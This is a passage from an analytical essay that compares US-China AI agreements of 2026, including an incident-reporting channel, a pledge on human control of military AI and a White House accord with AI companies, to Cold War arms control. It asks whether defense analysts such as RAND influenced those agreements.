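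They find little encouragement in history for an AI agreement. Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles, and although its neighbors knew, nobody enforced it. President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" program of 1953 spread nuclear materials and training for civilian use, and some of both ended up in weapons programs. They expect an AI agreement to spread AI in the same way. They argue that the United States should instead deny China advanced chips, the tools to make them and cloud access to them, and cite estimates that the Western lead in these inputs could last five to ten years.

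Dodge and Hochberg make a serious case, and their best point is correct: a country that is ahead has more to lose from an equal limit. But limits need not be equal. The 1972 agreement on offensive weapons allowed the Soviet Union more launchers because the United States had advantages in other areas. A ceiling that preserved some American lead would answer Dodge and Hochberg's objection, though China would sign it only if it feared something worse than being behind, such as an American system that nobody could control.

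Dodge and Hochberg are too dismissive of inspection, given that they recommend keeping chips out of China. If the United States can track chips closely enough to do that, it has learned something about how to count them. Dodge and Hochberg admit that the present controls leak. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers with restricted chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organizations seeking such chips through cloud services. They can fairly answer that leaks harm a treaty more than an embargo, because an embargo that stops 80 percent of the chips still slows China down a good deal, while a treaty with 20 percent cheating may leave the honest side behind.

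The Soviet record is also more mixed than they suggest. The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. But American satellites found it, and the Soviet Union never built the nationwide defense that the treaty prohibited. A radar is much easier to photograph than a training run, so this example supports treaties about large buildings more than treaties about software.

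Supporters of arms control answer that governments should begin before the technology is settled. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) appeared in the Arms Control Association's magazine, *Arms Control Today*, in the same month as Dodge and Hochberg's paper. In it, the organizers of a new initiative say they want governments, AI firms, security experts and people concerned with human survival to shape the technology together. They warn that choices made now will limit what can be done later.

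The history of missiles with multiple warheads suggests that a limit may be easiest to check when the leading country is least willing to accept it. The United States began flight-testing these weapons in 1968 and deploying them in 1970. A test ban might have worked before deployment, because other countries can watch a missile test from a distance, but American officials did not want a ban in 1968 because they were ahead. By 1972 the warheads were on missiles, where satellites could not count them. The United States is now ahead in AI, so it may be similarly unwilling to accept limits while they are easiest to check.

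In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), Matthijs Maas drew a hopeful lesson from the nuclear experts. Building on Adler's work, he argued that organized networks of experts can start arms control, and that shared norms can slow the spread of even a very useful weapon. His lesson applies better to scientists who organized outside government, as the opponents of missile defense did, than to analysts paid by an air force.

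Some current arguments for restraint come from outside the defense world. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published by the online law and security forum Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country. The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues supports this only when the added danger is large enough and each side expects the other to hold back. The two positions are closer than they look, because much of the disagreement is about how large the danger is and who could check compliance.

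For now, the need for verification makes the prediction more likely to hold. An analyst who proposes a ceiling has to explain how to inspect China's data centers, while one who proposes protecting data centers better does not.

### The agreements of 2026

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

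Trump and Xi began again at a summit in Washington in September 2026, where they agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the two governments described the agreement in nearly the same words, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese government used "AI". They also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

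The channel is a stability measure much like the 1963 hotline. It requires little of either country and leaves both free to build whatever they like. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other.

In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). The governments planned to exchange their best methods for testing models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Sharing these methods resembles Schelling's advice to buy a distrusted partner a padlock, because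 Americans are safer if Chinese developers can recognize a dangerous system. Dodge and Hochberg would presumably see it as another way to give technology to a rival. Sharing tests reveals less than sharing the models themselves, but a method for finding a dangerous ability can also help someone develop it.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to involve humans in any military decision that uses AI. He said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This counts against a strict version of the prediction, since each country would forgo something it might otherwise do. But it is a mild restraint that leaves both countries free to develop the weapons, and neither could easily tell whether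 the other's officers had thought about an AI system's recommendation or merely approved it. Maas had warned in 2019 that promises of human control would often be inadequate, because complicated systems have accidents that their operators cannot prevent.

In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead and defended restrictions on selling chips to China. He saw no conflict between the agreement and the competition. An agreement that an official can describe this way restricts his own country very little.

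The third agreement was between the White House and American companies. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it mentions possible future laws or regulations. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were taking responsibility for safety.

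Outside evaluation could lead to restraint if a company had to hold back a model that failed. But under the accord, the companies police themselves and can continue at whatever pace they choose. The accord may also create work for organizations such as METR and RAND, giving them an interest in auditing AI development and less interest in stopping it. Wilson made a similar point about nuclear scientists who wanted research to continue whatever happened to the weapons.

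### Whether analysts had a hand in them

None of these reports credits a defense analyst or a research organization with shaping any of the three agreements. Berkowitz writes that in meetings before the September summit, Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel, and Bessent said Trump had directed the dialogue. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, had reported that Bessent would lead the American delegation. Scholars at Fudan University, also citing Reuters, wrote that the two countries' trade negotiators were mainly coordinating the talks. A RAND strategist whose contacts are in the Pentagon would have had no obvious access to those talks.

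Specialists had worked on the problem. The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit research group, has a project on communications that could keep a conflict from escalating. But *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the institute, commented on plans for the incident line that American officials had already announced. RAND had also raised the possibility of cooperation a year before the summit, but that timing is weak evidence of influence, as it was for Schelling and the hotline.

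The companies' involvement is easier to trace. ABC News reports that OpenAI called for secure channels between governments and operators of critical infrastructure in the week of the summit, and that Altman, Musk and other executives attended the state dinner. This shows that they had access at the right time, though it doesn't prove that they caused the agreement either. No comparable record exists for the analysts.

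Evidence of what analysts contributed may still emerge. Historians took years to learn what Kennedy had read about Berlin, and a memorandum on incident reporting may be in a Treasury file. For now, the agreements are better evidence of what governments will accept than of what analysts bring them.

These modest results are weak evidence even about governments, because early agreements between rivals tend to be modest anyway. Suppose a first agreement has a 90 percent chance of containing no serious limit if the prediction is right, and a 70 percent chance if it is wrong. Someone who started at 50 percent should raise the prediction's probability to only about 56 percent after seeing an agreement with no serious limit. Sarah Kreps gave ABC News a simpler explanation for the results. Both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but both have also said that AI is valuable for global competition,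 which makes strong joint action difficult.

### What would count for or against the prediction

The strongest evidence against the nuclear comparison would be records that connect an analyst to a burdensome limit, such as a ban on companies letting AI run its own research without human supervision, or a cap on the computing power used to train one model. The comparison would fail if drafts or memoranda showed that officials took the idea from RAND and accepted it despite objections from the armed forces or the companies. If voters forced the decision and analysts only wrote the inspection rules, the episode would look more like the ABM Treaty.

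The prediction would gain support if officials adopted only some of the analysts' proposals, for example by paying for protected data centers and better intelligence on China, as Mazarr and the Rideout strategy recommend, while ignoring Mazarr's proposal to promise not to attack Chinese projects. The Air Force was similarly selective with RAND's advice when it repaired its warning system but did not build the shelters.

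The incident channel offers an earlier test of the prediction. If American and Chinese officials begin by reporting accidents and later agree that certain test results must stop a release, a stability measure will have led to restraint, which would count against the prediction. The prediction would gain support if officials still used the channel only to send messages after several years and a serious accident.

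Researchers could test how much funding matters by sorting RAND's AI reports by sponsor and by whether they recommend a limit. If 10 of 40 reports funded by gifts recommended one, but only 1 of 40 funded by the armed services did, the sponsor would seem to matter a great deal. But donors may choose analysts who already agree with them, so the best comparison would be between reports by the same people under different sponsors.
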